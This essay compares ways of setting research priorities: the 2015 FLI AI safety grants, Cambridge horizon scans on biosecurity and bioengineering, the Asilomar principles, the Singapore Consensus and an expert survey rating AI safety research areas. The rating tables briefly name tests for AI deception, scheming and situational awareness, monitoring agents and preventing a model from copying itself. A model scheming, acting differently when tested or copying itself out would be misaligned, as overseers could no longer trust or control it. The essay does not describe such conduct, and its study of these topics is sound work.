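- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. They were somewhat likely to do similar work regardless.
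- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer program. Open Philanthropy had since made its own grants to both and expected these two to be valuable.

The judgements came largely from Daniel Dewey, who had low confidence in them because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He was also partly assessing his own work, since he had helped to draft the priorities document and run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. This makes the update's lukewarm assessments of so many of the grants more notable.

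For the competition as a whole, the update cites the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. It adds that the competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy probably contributed little to those totals. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money, but was less sure they were worth the considerable time he had spent. The staff were also surprised that many three-year projects had budgets of only around $60,000 a year, less than they would expect a single graduate student to cost.

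The most important lesson in the update is about relabelling. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that nominally address AI safety but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway. A published list makes this easier, because applicants can see which words the funder is looking for. A researcher who has spent ten years proving software correct can read the section on verification, add a paragraph about advanced AI and send in her usual proposal. Her project will then appear under the right heading in a table like the one above, even though the list has not changed her research. Some of the 32 grants that match a heading may be of this kind, but it is impossible to tell which from the published descriptions.

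A second lesson was that paying multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants made it harder for grantees to plan and hire. The institute paid them this way because of how it received its money. A third lesson was that academics such as Stuart Russell might have more influence over government funders than Open Philanthropy had expected.

### A later call with a narrower list

Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals in technical AI safety listed 21 research areas and had a planned budget of about $40 million. The 2015 call was open to work in law, economics, forecasting, policy and education, as well as computer science. By the sorting above, 14 of the 37 grants from 2015 would fall outside a purely technical call.

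A call built around named areas constrains applicants more than the 2015 call did. In 2015 the examples illustrated a very broad rule, and a proposal that matched none of them was still eligible. Under a call limited to named areas, an applicant with an idea outside them has to guess whether it is worth applying. The funder gains more control over what people propose, and reviewers can compare similar projects, but mistakes in the list do more harm. The survey's omission of calibration did little harm in 2015 because Li could still apply. Under a stricter call, he might have proposed something else or not applied.

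### Whether the list made a difference

The 2015 competition shows that a list can lead to grants within six months, and that reviewers can choose between projects even when the list is unranked. The survey's headings are so broad that almost any project on the effects or safety of AI would fit under one of them, so the fact that 32 of the 37 grants fit does not show that the survey caused researchers to take up its questions.

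A more serious problem is that the same people influenced both the list and the grants. MIRI's technical agenda was one of the survey's main sources. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein then won a grant to study corrigible agents and what an AI system should do when its goals do not match its picture of the world. Both topics are in the survey because MIRI was already working on them. Russell helped draft the priorities document and won a grant for research on how machines can learn human values. He and Fallenstein would very likely have wanted to do this work even if nobody had written a list.

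The clearest evidence of influence involves a government funder rather than the grant applicants. Open Philanthropy reports that an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell then argued for language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. The publicity may also have contributed to a DARPA program on AI systems that explain their decisions, though Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence of a connection. In the NSF case, the letter mattered because it led an official to a well-known professor, and the individual questions in the survey may have played no part.

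Finding out what the list changed would require knowing what the same researchers would have proposed without it. Comparing the winners' later work with that of the 38 or so finalists who missed out could show what the money achieved, but not what the list achieved, because both groups had access to it. To measure the list's effect, the institute would have had to vary who received it, for example by sending the full survey to a random half of the people who asked about the competition and only the short call to the rest. Nobody ran such an experiment in 2015, though researchers in conservation and Antarctic science have since looked for signs that lists in their own fields had an influence.

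## Lists made by invited groups through proposals, votes and consensus

By the time the Future of Life Institute compiled its survey in 2015, conservation scientists had spent ten years developing a way to make such lists with a larger group and a vote. William Sutherland of Cambridge University ran the prototype in 2005 to find the 100 ecological questions of most interest to policy-makers in Britain, according to Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014).

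A later guide to the method by Sutherland and colleagues describes how that first exercise worked. Its 39 participants consulted their colleagues and collected 1,003 questions from 654 people. They then met for two days to cut the list. Only the policy-makers voted, while the academics helped with the wording and pointed out questions that researchers had already answered. The voters marked about a tenth of the questions on a set of posters with gold stars, worth two points, and about another tenth with silver stars, worth one point. Questions without a star were dropped. On the second day, three groups chose 33, 33 and 34 of the remaining 188 questions.

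When participants vote by putting stars on a poster, they can see how others have voted and may avoid using their stars on questions that have none. To address this, some later exercises held the first vote in the weeks before the workshop, when participants could score the questions separately. In a 2010 search for emerging conservation issues, only the organiser knew who had proposed each issue, and the proposer could not speak until two other people had spoken. Every exercise also let participants bring back items that an earlier round had rejected.

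After several exercises the procedure had a fairly standard form:

1. The organisers define the subject and invite up to about 40 people. They choose them deliberately, to cover different disciplines, regions and kinds of employer.
2. Participants gather questions from colleagues. The organisers sort these into themes and often merge the duplicates.
3. Participants vote on the themes they know about.
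4. At a workshop, groups of about 8 to 12 people reword the surviving questions and cut them further.
5. Everybody meets to settle the last places, then edits and signs the resulting article.

Sutherland and colleagues like joint authorship because it gives participants a sense of ownership. It also makes the people best placed to criticise the list its co-authors.

The numbers vary a good deal between exercises:

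| Exercise | Participants | Candidates | Left before the final stage | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecology in the UK (2006) | 39 | 1,003 | 188 | 100 |
| Global conservation (2009) | 44 | 2,291 | 258 | 100 |
| Biological engineering (2017) | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| UK biological security (2021) | 41 | 450 | 173 | 80 |

Other groups have used the procedure for agriculture, forestry and mineralogy. Future Earth's *Strategic Research Agenda 2014 priority-setting workshop begins* (2014) explains that the organisation, an international research programme on the environment, adopted it to set its research agenda. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, working with Sutherland, applied it to the risks of biology in the last two exercises in the table.

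### The rules for an admissible question

The 2015 survey mixed broad fields with small programming tasks. Sutherland's procedure is meant to prevent such mixing through rules about what participants may propose. For the exercise on UK biological security, Kemp and colleagues told participants that each question must be answerable by a realistic research design, be appropriate in scale and scope, and have a factual answer "that does not depend on value judgments". Each question also had to contain a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome. Sutherland and colleagues add that a question should not be a general topic or be answerable with just "yes", "no" or "it all depends".

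Suppose a participant is worried about laboratory accidents. "By how much do unannounced inspections reduce accidental infections among laboratory staff?" passes, and a researcher can see roughly how to study it. "Laboratory safety" fails because it is a topic rather than a question. "Is it better to inspect laboratories every year?" fails because it can be answered yes or no. "Should Britain ban experiments that make viruses more transmissible?" fails because two people could agree on all the risks and benefits and still weigh them differently.

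These rules improve the questions but exclude some important ones, such as how much people alive today should sacrifice to protect later generations. The answer to that question affects how much any of this research is worth. Much of the 2015 AI survey would also fail the rules. For example, no measurement can settle its question about what an AI system should do if its goal refers to something that does not exist.

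Requiring a realistic research design is a crude test of tractability. It removes hopeless questions, but also those for which nobody has found a method yet, even if they are important. In 2015, for example, nobody could break down the task of reading a machine's intentions into small projects, so a strict organiser might have removed it from the list.

Voters' values still affect which questions they choose, because the rule about values applies only to the answers. Participants also don't always follow the rules. In an American conservation exercise, they screened the candidate questions against the criteria before the workshop, but at the workshop the criteria became "aspirational". Some questions on the UK biosecurity list also break the rules. Question 6 is about what principles and policies the UK should adopt towards newly created species, such as extinct animals that scientists bring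 back. Questions 78 and 80 are about how to balance the benefits of research against the danger of weapons or misuse. A researcher could find out what various groups think about these matters, but the answers would still depend on values. Question 52, "How do we manage 'information hazards'?", is barely narrower than a topic.

### Eighty questions for UK biological security

In April 2019, a panel of six invited 59 experts to take part, and 41 agreed. The panel included Sutherland and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It had picked eight topics, among them pandemics, plant disease, invasive species and "dual use" research, which people can use for harm as well as good. The 41 came from 12 universities, five government agencies and five other institutes, along with a business representative and a parliamentarian.

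Each participant had to submit 5 to 25 questions after consulting colleagues. Together they consulted another 168 experts, 60 of whom supplied questions directly. The organisers merged the overlapping questions and sorted the remaining 450 into six categories of roughly equal size.

In June, 32 participants voted anonymously. They could vote in any category they knew enough about, and had to choose the top 10% of its questions, which would be seven or eight in a category of 75. Kemp and colleagues report how many categories each person voted in:

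| Categories voted in | Voters | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Total | 32 | 103 |

Eight people, a quarter of the voters, therefore cast nearly half of the ballots. Either they were unusually well informed about subjects as different as bee diseases and weapons treaties, or they voted on subjects they knew less about. This system gives less influence to people who vote only on what they know.

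Since everyone chose the same share of the questions in each category, the vote could not show how questions in different categories compared, such as whether the best question on invasive species mattered more than the tenth best on pandemics.

That comparison came only at the workshop on 17 July, which 35 participants attended. In the morning, small groups reworded the questions in each category and removed some. In the afternoon, two larger groups sorted the rest into gold, silver and bronze. Gold questions were compelling and likely to make the final list, silver ones were generally suitable and had a decent chance, and bronze ones were of lower quality but still promising. The groups rated 80 questions gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze.

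In the final session, the whole group moved ten of the 80 gold questions down to silver and one down to bronze, and replaced them with eight silver questions and three bronze ones. The other 69 stayed gold. The group used majority voting only at this stage. Before that, the organisers had looked for consensus on each question.

Three questions went from the lowest class to the final list in one session, which suggests that the boundaries between the classes were not very firm. The size of the list was also somewhat arbitrary. The definitions of gold, silver and bronze all mention a "final 100", so the organisers probably planned for 100 questions and settled for 80 when they saw how many were gold. A funder should not assume that the 81st question is much worse than the 80th.

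The final list has 18 questions on disease, 17 on governance, 15 on invasive species, 13 on misuse, 11 on communication and behaviour, and 6 on bioengineering. Invasive species have almost as many questions as misuse and bioengineering together because the organisers adopted the British government's broad definition of biological security, which covers threats to the economy and the environment, and invited people who knew about invasive species. With a narrower definition and different invitees, those 15 questions would have been about other subjects.

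The gaps also reflect who was invited. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that no participant specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, though several had some experience of both. Only one of the 80 questions is about drug-resistant infections, and none is mainly about laboratory accidents. Consulting 168 outsiders did not fill these gaps, perhaps because people tend to consult colleagues who work on similar things.

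They also admit that they took no special steps to find neglected questions with unusually large effects, and suggest that a future workshop could appoint devil's advocates to challenge the majority view. This is a serious omission for catastrophic risks, because if only two people in a group of 32 understand a rare but terrible danger, a question about it may get just two votes.

The rules also did not address whether an answer would be safe to publish. Question 27 asks which changes would make bird and other non-human influenza viruses spread among people and cause a pandemic. The answer could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain, but it could also help somebody build one. Question 52, on information hazards, is about this kind of finding. The list includes both questions without indicating that a funder would need to decide which should come first.

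The workshop took place only months before the first cases of Covid-19. The group anticipated the problems that any serious outbreak would raise better than it anticipated which family of viruses would cause the next one. Four of the list's questions are about influenza and none mentions coronaviruses. But question 35 is about how Britain could carry out a quarantine and get people to comply, and others cover early detection and models of behaviour during outbreaks.

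### Broad and narrow issues in the 2017 scan

The earlier Cambridge exercise was a *horizon scan*, which looks for emerging issues that are not yet widely known. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes how 27 participants from the UK and the US each submitted short summaries of two to five issues. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 70 issues.

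They had tried to keep these similar in *granularity*, meaning how broad or narrow each item is. As a guide, they sent participants one example framed at five levels. Level 1, dual-use research in general, was too broad, and level 5, a single symposium on a moratorium on "gain-of-function" research, was too narrow. Gain-of-function research gives organisms new properties and can make a virus more dangerous. Level 3, the target, was the changing regulation of these experiments, with the American moratorium and the symposium as illustrations.

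Without such guidance, broad issues tend to score higher because they contain the narrow ones. Suppose one rater worries about the regulation of gene-edited crops, another about mail-order DNA and a third about amateur laboratories. Each gives her own issue 900 points and the other two 300, so every issue averages 500. If "regulation of bioengineering" is added to the list, each rater has a reason to give it 900 because it includes her own worry, and it wins easily. Yet a funder learns less from it than from any of the three narrow issues.

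Sutherland and colleagues notice that groups tend to merge or expand questions during discussion, since broader questions attract more support. They didn't rank the 2006 list of ecological questions because they thought a ranking would increase the pressure to make questions broad. They also suggest that longer final lists may help keep questions narrow, as people have less need to pack several concerns into one item. Kemp and colleagues had facilitators push the group towards a mix of general and specific questions, and the resulting list ranges from particular amino acids in influenza viruses to the best way to change human behaviour.

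### How z-scores change a ranking

In the scan, each participant gave each issue between 1 and 1,000 points for suitability, a combination of plausibility, novelty and potential impact on society. Some people spread their scores across the whole scale, while others keep them all close to the middle. In a simple average, those who spread their scores have much more influence.

Wintle and colleagues corrected for this with *z-scores*. They subtracted each rater's own mean from each of her scores, then divided the result by her standard deviation, a measure of how widely her scores vary. Here is an invented example with two raters and three issues:

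| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 510 | 500 | 490 | 500 | 10 |
| Rater B | 100 | 500 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Average of raw scores | 305 | 500 | 695 | | |
| Rater A's z-score | 1 | 0 | −1 | | |
| Rater B's z-score | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Average of z-scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

The two raters rank the issues in opposite orders. Issue 3 has by far the highest raw average, because B's gaps of 400 points outweigh A's gaps of 10. When the ratings are converted to z-scores, they cancel out and all three issues tie.

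Whether this is an improvement depends on what the scores meant, which nobody can tell from the scores alone. If A uses a narrow range out of caution, she deserves the same influence as B, and using z-scores gives her that influence. But if A thinks the three issues are nearly equal, while B has strong reasons to think that issue 3 is far more suitable, the raw average is closer to what they believe. Using z-scores then inflates A's trivial preference enough to block B's serious one.

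Sutherland and colleagues prefer to average ranks, which also limits the influence of extreme scorers. In this example ranks would give the same three-way tie. But ranks discard the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which z-scores keep. A rater who gives 900, 500 and 490 points clearly favours the first issue and hardly distinguishes the other two. Her z-scores are about 1.15, −0.56 and −0.60, while her ranks are 1, 2 and 3.

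### From 70 issues to 20

The z-scores from the first round determined most of the shortlist, but participants could adjust it by hand. They kept two issues that were about to be cut, and a third was restored later. The organisers also split one issue into two and combined two pairs of others. That left 34 issues for the workshop.

Before the group met, two or three people looked into each issue and collected evidence on whether it was plausible, new and important. They were generally not experts on the issue and had not proposed it. This is a sensible precaution, because a proposer has a stake in the issue and knows the arguments for it better than those against it.

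At the workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed every issue, then scored them all again in private. Those scores determined 18 of the final 20 places, and participants changed the other two. They decided that one issue was an example of another, so they merged the two and added number 21. They also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which they thought fell outside biological engineering, with a slightly lower-scoring issue.

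Wintle and colleagues are unusually open about how much the participants disagreed. For the first round, they report a Kendall's W of 0.150, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. This agreement was statistically significant but weak, although they call it "substantial and statistically highly significant". The tiny p-value shows only that the participants were not ranking at random. The typical correlation between two people's rankings was about 0.11, and 48 of the 210 pairs had a statistically significant correlation.

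Even so, the group's average is more reliable than this suggests, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The 210 pairs imply 21 raters. If n raters have an average correlation of r with one another, the standard formula for the expected correlation between their combined scores and those of a second, similar group is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 21 raters and a correlation of 0.11, this comes to about 0.72. Repeating the first round with similar people would therefore produce a recognisably similar ranking, but many issues near the cut-off would cross it. The estimate does not apply to a repeat with different kinds of people. Everyone in the scan worked in the UK or the US, and Wintle and colleagues particularly regret the absence of participants from China.

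The top 20 issues had such similar scores that they were grouped by how soon they might matter instead of being ranked. More of the 20 were about medicine than about farming or the environment, although fewer of the participants worked on medicine, so the participants evidently did not just vote for their own subjects.

The aim of a horizon scan also limits what it can show about priorities. Novelty was part of the suitability score, and participants could lose interest in an issue because everybody already took it seriously. For example, the extreme risk from small groups with malicious intent and better access to resources may have missed the list because the field had already discussed it so widely. Wintle and colleagues stress that the final issues are not necessarily the most important ones. A funder who forgot this could conclude that artificial photosynthesis deserves more attention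 than bioterrorism because it is on the list.

### What a larger group adds

These exercises draw on far more people than a list by a few authors does. The UK biosecurity exercise had 41 participants, who consulted 168 other people, for a total several times the number credited in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI survey. Kemp and colleagues also published all 450 candidate questions, so critics can check whether the group overlooked a question or considered and rejected it, which they can't do for the Institute's survey.

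Private votes let junior researchers disagree with famous ones. In the 2017 scan, private scores given after the discussion largely determined the result. In the UK biosecurity exercise, however, the anonymous vote in June only informed the July workshop, where groups made the decisions face to face and shy participants had much less protection.

The second round of scoring lets people revise their opinions after hearing the evidence. This helps when one participant knows that an idea has already failed in the laboratory, but it can also lead others to adopt a confident speaker's mistake.

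The organisers still have considerable power. In the UK biosecurity exercise, the six people who chose the topics and the guests also led the workshop sessions. This is reasonable, since Sutherland and colleagues consider it essential for facilitators to know the subject, but experts usually have opinions about it too. In the American and Canadian conservation exercises, the organisers asked facilitators to make clear when they were giving their own opinions, an easy precaution that others could copy.

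These lists do not give funders an estimate of marginal value. The rules require a question to be answerable and unanswered, so they treat tractability and neglectedness only as pass-or-fail tests. A question counts as unanswered whether one graduate student or a hundred laboratories are working on it. The participants also did not estimate how much it would cost to answer each question.

### Principles that 90% of a conference supported

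Conferences on AI have used looser procedures. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, the Future of Life Institute wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Participants were free to make value judgements, which Sutherland's rules exclude, and the meeting produced principles such as "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided".

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how conference organisers and attendees chose a list of AI principles. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a draft list. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the list, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every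 version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

A threshold that high favours statements that hardly anyone minds over statements that most people care about. Suppose 100 people use the same rule to choose research questions:

| | Question X | Question Y |
|---|---|---|
| Consider it the most important on the list | 88 | 0 |
| Consider it minor but acceptable | 0 | 95 |
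| Reject it | 12 | 5 |
| Total support | 88% | 95% |
| Result with a 90% threshold | dropped | kept |

If these people had voted for their favourites, X would have had 88 votes and Y none, but under the 90% rule only Y makes the list. Any 11 people can block a question, whether they know of a fatal flaw in it, have misunderstood it or think the answer might embarrass their employer.

Leaving out disputed items may be acceptable for a set of principles, whose purpose is to show what a divided field can accept. It makes less sense for a list of research questions, because a funder needs only one capable team to take up a question, and a dispute about whether a danger is real can be a good reason to investigate it.

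Broad support can also hide disagreement about priorities. One of the 23 principles advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported it because he thought researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also supported it, but he was bothered by what he saw as its implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about job losses and terrorists. Their endorsements count equally, though the two men would probably fund very different research.

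Readers can infer little from the threshold about what is missing from the list. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) criticizes the list for including transparency only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. A broader principle may have fallen short of the threshold with, say, 85% support, or nobody may have proposed one. The institute's account of the process does not list the versions that failed, so the omission is not evidence that the participants opposed transparency.

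### The Singapore Consensus and its successor

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the closest recent equivalent of the 2015 AI survey. It came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with over 100 participants from 11 countries, and divides technical research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment.

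A committee of eight wrote the first draft, drawing on about a dozen earlier agendas, some from AI companies, and on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science. They sent the draft to all participants, then revised it several times after written comments and discussion at the conference. The document is meant to present "points of broad consensus", but it describes no vote and sets no threshold for consensus. The drafters presumably judged for themselves when agreement was broad enough.

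In Sutherland's procedure, participants propose the candidates before anyone sees a list, whereas participants in Singapore commented on a draft that already had a structure. At that stage, participants can easily ask for another paragraph, but it is much harder for them to argue that the draft has the wrong chapters. The committee therefore probably had more influence than any panel in the Cambridge exercises. Two of its members, Russell and Tegmark, had also helped to draft the 2015 priorities document, though many other people have joined the discussion since then.

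Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with over 100 participants from 13 countries. It produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. The new steering committee included all eight members of the earlier committee and six others. The new document updates the old one, so similarities between the two are weak evidence that an independent group would reach the same conclusions.

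The main change is a fourth area of research, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 this was a short section at the end of the chapter on control. The writers made it a separate area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased over the year. They also give more weight to models that anyone can download and modify, and to tests that still work when an AI system can tell it is being tested. Regular updates are an advantage over the 2015 survey, which was never updated. But neither document ranks its priorities or estimates what progress on them would cost.

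The organisers of both documents excluded research on AI policy in advance. That fits poorly with the 2026 edition's own observation that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. The edition describes the science on AI-generated sexual images of children and other image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and suggests that progress there now depends mainly on common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. If this is right, some of the most valuable research would be about how to get companies to use the tools they already have, and much of that is policy research.

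## Questionnaires in which specialists rate research areas

A rating questionnaire gives each research area a number, which produces the ranking that the Singapore documents lack. O'Brien and colleagues collected ratings of 105 technical areas for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and published the results in May 2025. They asked about importance and tractability separately, which is an advantage. Even *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, covers the severity of risks but not the tractability of remedies.

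AE Studio's earlier *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* is based on replies from about 125 people who study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that these researchers were very good at predicting how their community as a whole would judge the promise of different research directions. Funders may therefore learn more from this kind of ranking than researchers do. The same researchers doubted that existing research covered the plausible approaches well, which is a problem for any questionnaire whose list comes from existing research.

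### A candidate list drawn from the literature

O'Brien's team took most of its first list of research areas from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review by Usman Anwar and colleagues. (Large language models are the systems behind chatbots.) In October and November 2024, about 15 specialists suggested additions, removals and changes, and a small group tested the questionnaire in December. The team made the final decisions, which it acknowledges were subjective. The finished list had 105 areas in 20 categories.

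The survey covers only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the computers it runs on. The team deliberately left out governance research, as the organisers in Singapore did, and also social research, so that it could study one kind of intervention in detail. The ranking therefore cannot show whether governance or social research would be a better use of a funder's money than technical work.

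Respondents suggested 16 further directions in their written comments, so the list had gaps even within its technical scope. The team found respondents by picking example publications for each area and inviting their authors. A survey built this way is likely to miss the most neglected research, because an approach that nobody had tried would have no publications and probably no entry on the list.

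### Fifty-three people, about five ratings per area

O'Brien and colleagues invited 470 researchers on 21 December 2024. In February they invited another 45 from fields where few people had replied. By 4 March, 53 of the 515 had rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3%, although they report it as 10.6%. Of the 43 who answered questions about their background, roughly half worked in academia, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science, and one worked mainly for a government.

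Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them. They were told that one category was enough and would take about ten minutes. They made 546 assessments in total, about ten per person but only about five per area.

Letting people choose which categories to rate means that a cryptographer doesn't have to guess about ethics. But it also means that different groups of people rate different categories. At most seven people rated each area of research on interactions between several AI systems. If those seven happened to be generous, the ratings for all six areas in that category would be higher. The z-scores that Wintle and colleagues used would not solve this. If a person rated only one category, subtracting her average rating removes any difference between that category and the others, whether it came from her generosity or the category's importance.

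People also tend to choose the field they work in, and may rate it highly because they know it best. Respondents had a further incentive to do so, because the introductory page said that the results would help guide funders. The replies were anonymous, so the team could not check whether people favoured their own research. They clearly did not all do so, since the three people who rated the theory of deep learning gave two of its areas an average of only 2 out of 5 for importance.

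### The leading areas

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They could also answer "I don't know".

- **Importance:** Solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** An "additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring significant, measurable progress.

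The team averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a *promise score*, which can range from 1 to 25. These areas scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets:

| | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
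| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how AI agents behave together | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
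| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of these areas are about detecting dangerous abilities early, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn scored lowest. The list also splits evaluation into many narrow areas, which gave it more chances to reach the top ten.

The team was struck that every area of multi-agent research reached the top 30. The full results do not support its claim that only one other category, tests in specific domains such as weapons and hacking, did the same. One of that category's four areas has no score, and all five areas in a third category, the science of evaluation, are in the top 25.

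### How one rating can change the order

The top area ranks first because all three people who rated its importance gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, its promise score would have been 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, putting it third. A 3 would have lowered the score to 18.42 and put it sixth. Eight of the 15 areas that the team calls most promising have only three or four importance ratings. By contrast, 16 people rated the importance of detecting hidden abilities, so if one of them had rated it a point lower, its score would have fallen by only 0.27.

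Averages of very few ratings are more likely to be extreme, and the ranking fits this pattern. Of the eight areas with just three importance ratings, three are in the top 12 and five are in the bottom nine. These positions may partly reflect real differences in importance, since the same people probably rated several of these areas and may have had good reasons. But a funder who reads only the top and bottom of the list will mostly see the areas with the fewest ratings.

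For a few areas the team published the variance of the ratings, which allows a rough estimate of the margin of error. The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by the number of raters. If the errors in importance (I) and tractability (T) are unrelated, the standard error of the promise score is about

√[(T × standard error of I)² + (I × standard error of T)²]

This gives a standard error of about 1.4 for the security of groups of agents. Within two standard errors either way, the area's score could be anywhere from about 15.4 to 21.1, and its rank anywhere from about 26th to second. Yet this is one of the five areas on which O'Brien and colleagues report the strongest agreement. The standard error for the detection of hidden abilities is only about 0.8, but by the same calculation its rank could still be anywhere from about third to 16th.

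### What the promise score measures

Multiplying importance by tractability resembles the formula for marginal value, but the ratings measure how strongly raters agree with a statement, not how much good the research would do. Suppose one rater thinks an area would prevent a few accidents that each kill 200 people, and another thinks it would prevent human extinction. Both can give it 5, because both can strongly agree that it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm.

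The numbers attached to the answers are also arbitrary. The team could have labelled them 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, or added the two averages instead of multiplying them. Access control, which means limiting who and what can reach a model's inner workings, got 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Here is its place under each method:

| Method | Place among 76 scored areas |
|---|---|
| Add the averages | joint 36th |
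| Multiply, with answers labelled 1 to 5 | 44th |
| Multiply, with answers labelled 0 to 4 | 48th |

Multiplying the two measures penalises an area that is strong on one and weak on the other, especially when the labels start at zero. The top area stays first under all three methods, so the choice of method matters mainly for uneven areas like access control.

The gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. Scores range from 4.67 to 21.25. If promise were proportional to the good done per dollar, the best area would be only about 4.6 times as good as the worst, and 80,000 Hours would treat a difference that small as a close call. If it is not proportional, the scores rank the areas but do not show how much less good a funder would do by choosing the 30th area instead of the first.

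Respondents were not asked how much money each area already received, so neglectedness enters the score only through the tractability ratings. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues describe the leading areas as "undercapitalized relative to risk". Their direct evidence from respondents is limited. Of 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people. The survey report also mentions $25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy for tests of AI agents, but the ratings cannot show whether that is enough.

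### Important areas that need more than $10 million

Several areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Secure supply chains for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
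| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampered models or data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Confidential computing keeps them in a protected part of the hardware while the model runs. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it has learned. Iterated distillation and amplification means using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones.

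The survey's summary counts eight such areas and describes them as "not tractable", but the full table lists nine. The summary probably leaves out the last one, which fits neither of the groups the summary describes (security engineering and the deep understanding of models). "Not tractable" is also too strong, because a rating of 3 is neutral and only two of the nine areas fell below it.

The team recommends larger programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security. That may be good advice, but the questionnaire had no question about whether $50 million over five years would succeed where $10 million over two would fail. A low rating could mean that the work is expensive, that nobody knows how to do it, or that it needs something money cannot buy.

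Research on how language models reason appears both here and among the 15 most promising areas. It should not be on the second list, because the team says that it included only areas averaging at least 4 on both measures, and this one averages 3.50 for tractability. Another area on that list, the safety of interacting agents, averages 3.86. Under the stated rule, the two should be replaced by communication and transparency between agents, ranked 16th, and *pluralistic value alignment*, ranked 19th, which tries to accommodate people with different values. The team evidently applied the rule in some places, because research on evaluation methods is 14th in the table but 12th in the text, which is its place without the two ineligible areas.

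### Twenty-nine areas without a score

The team excluded 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. The excluded areas included ways to audit AI systems, ways to prevent a few organisations from gaining too much power through AI, and tests of whether AI can do AI research.

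A missing score does not mean that specialists rated the area low. The team had invited similar numbers of specialists in each category, so the imbalance arose from who replied and what they chose to rate. The definition of severe harm, which appeared on the first page, may have contributed. A researcher who studies unfair loan decisions could have seen the figures of 100 deaths or $10 billion there and concluded that the survey was not meant for her.

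### A directional reading

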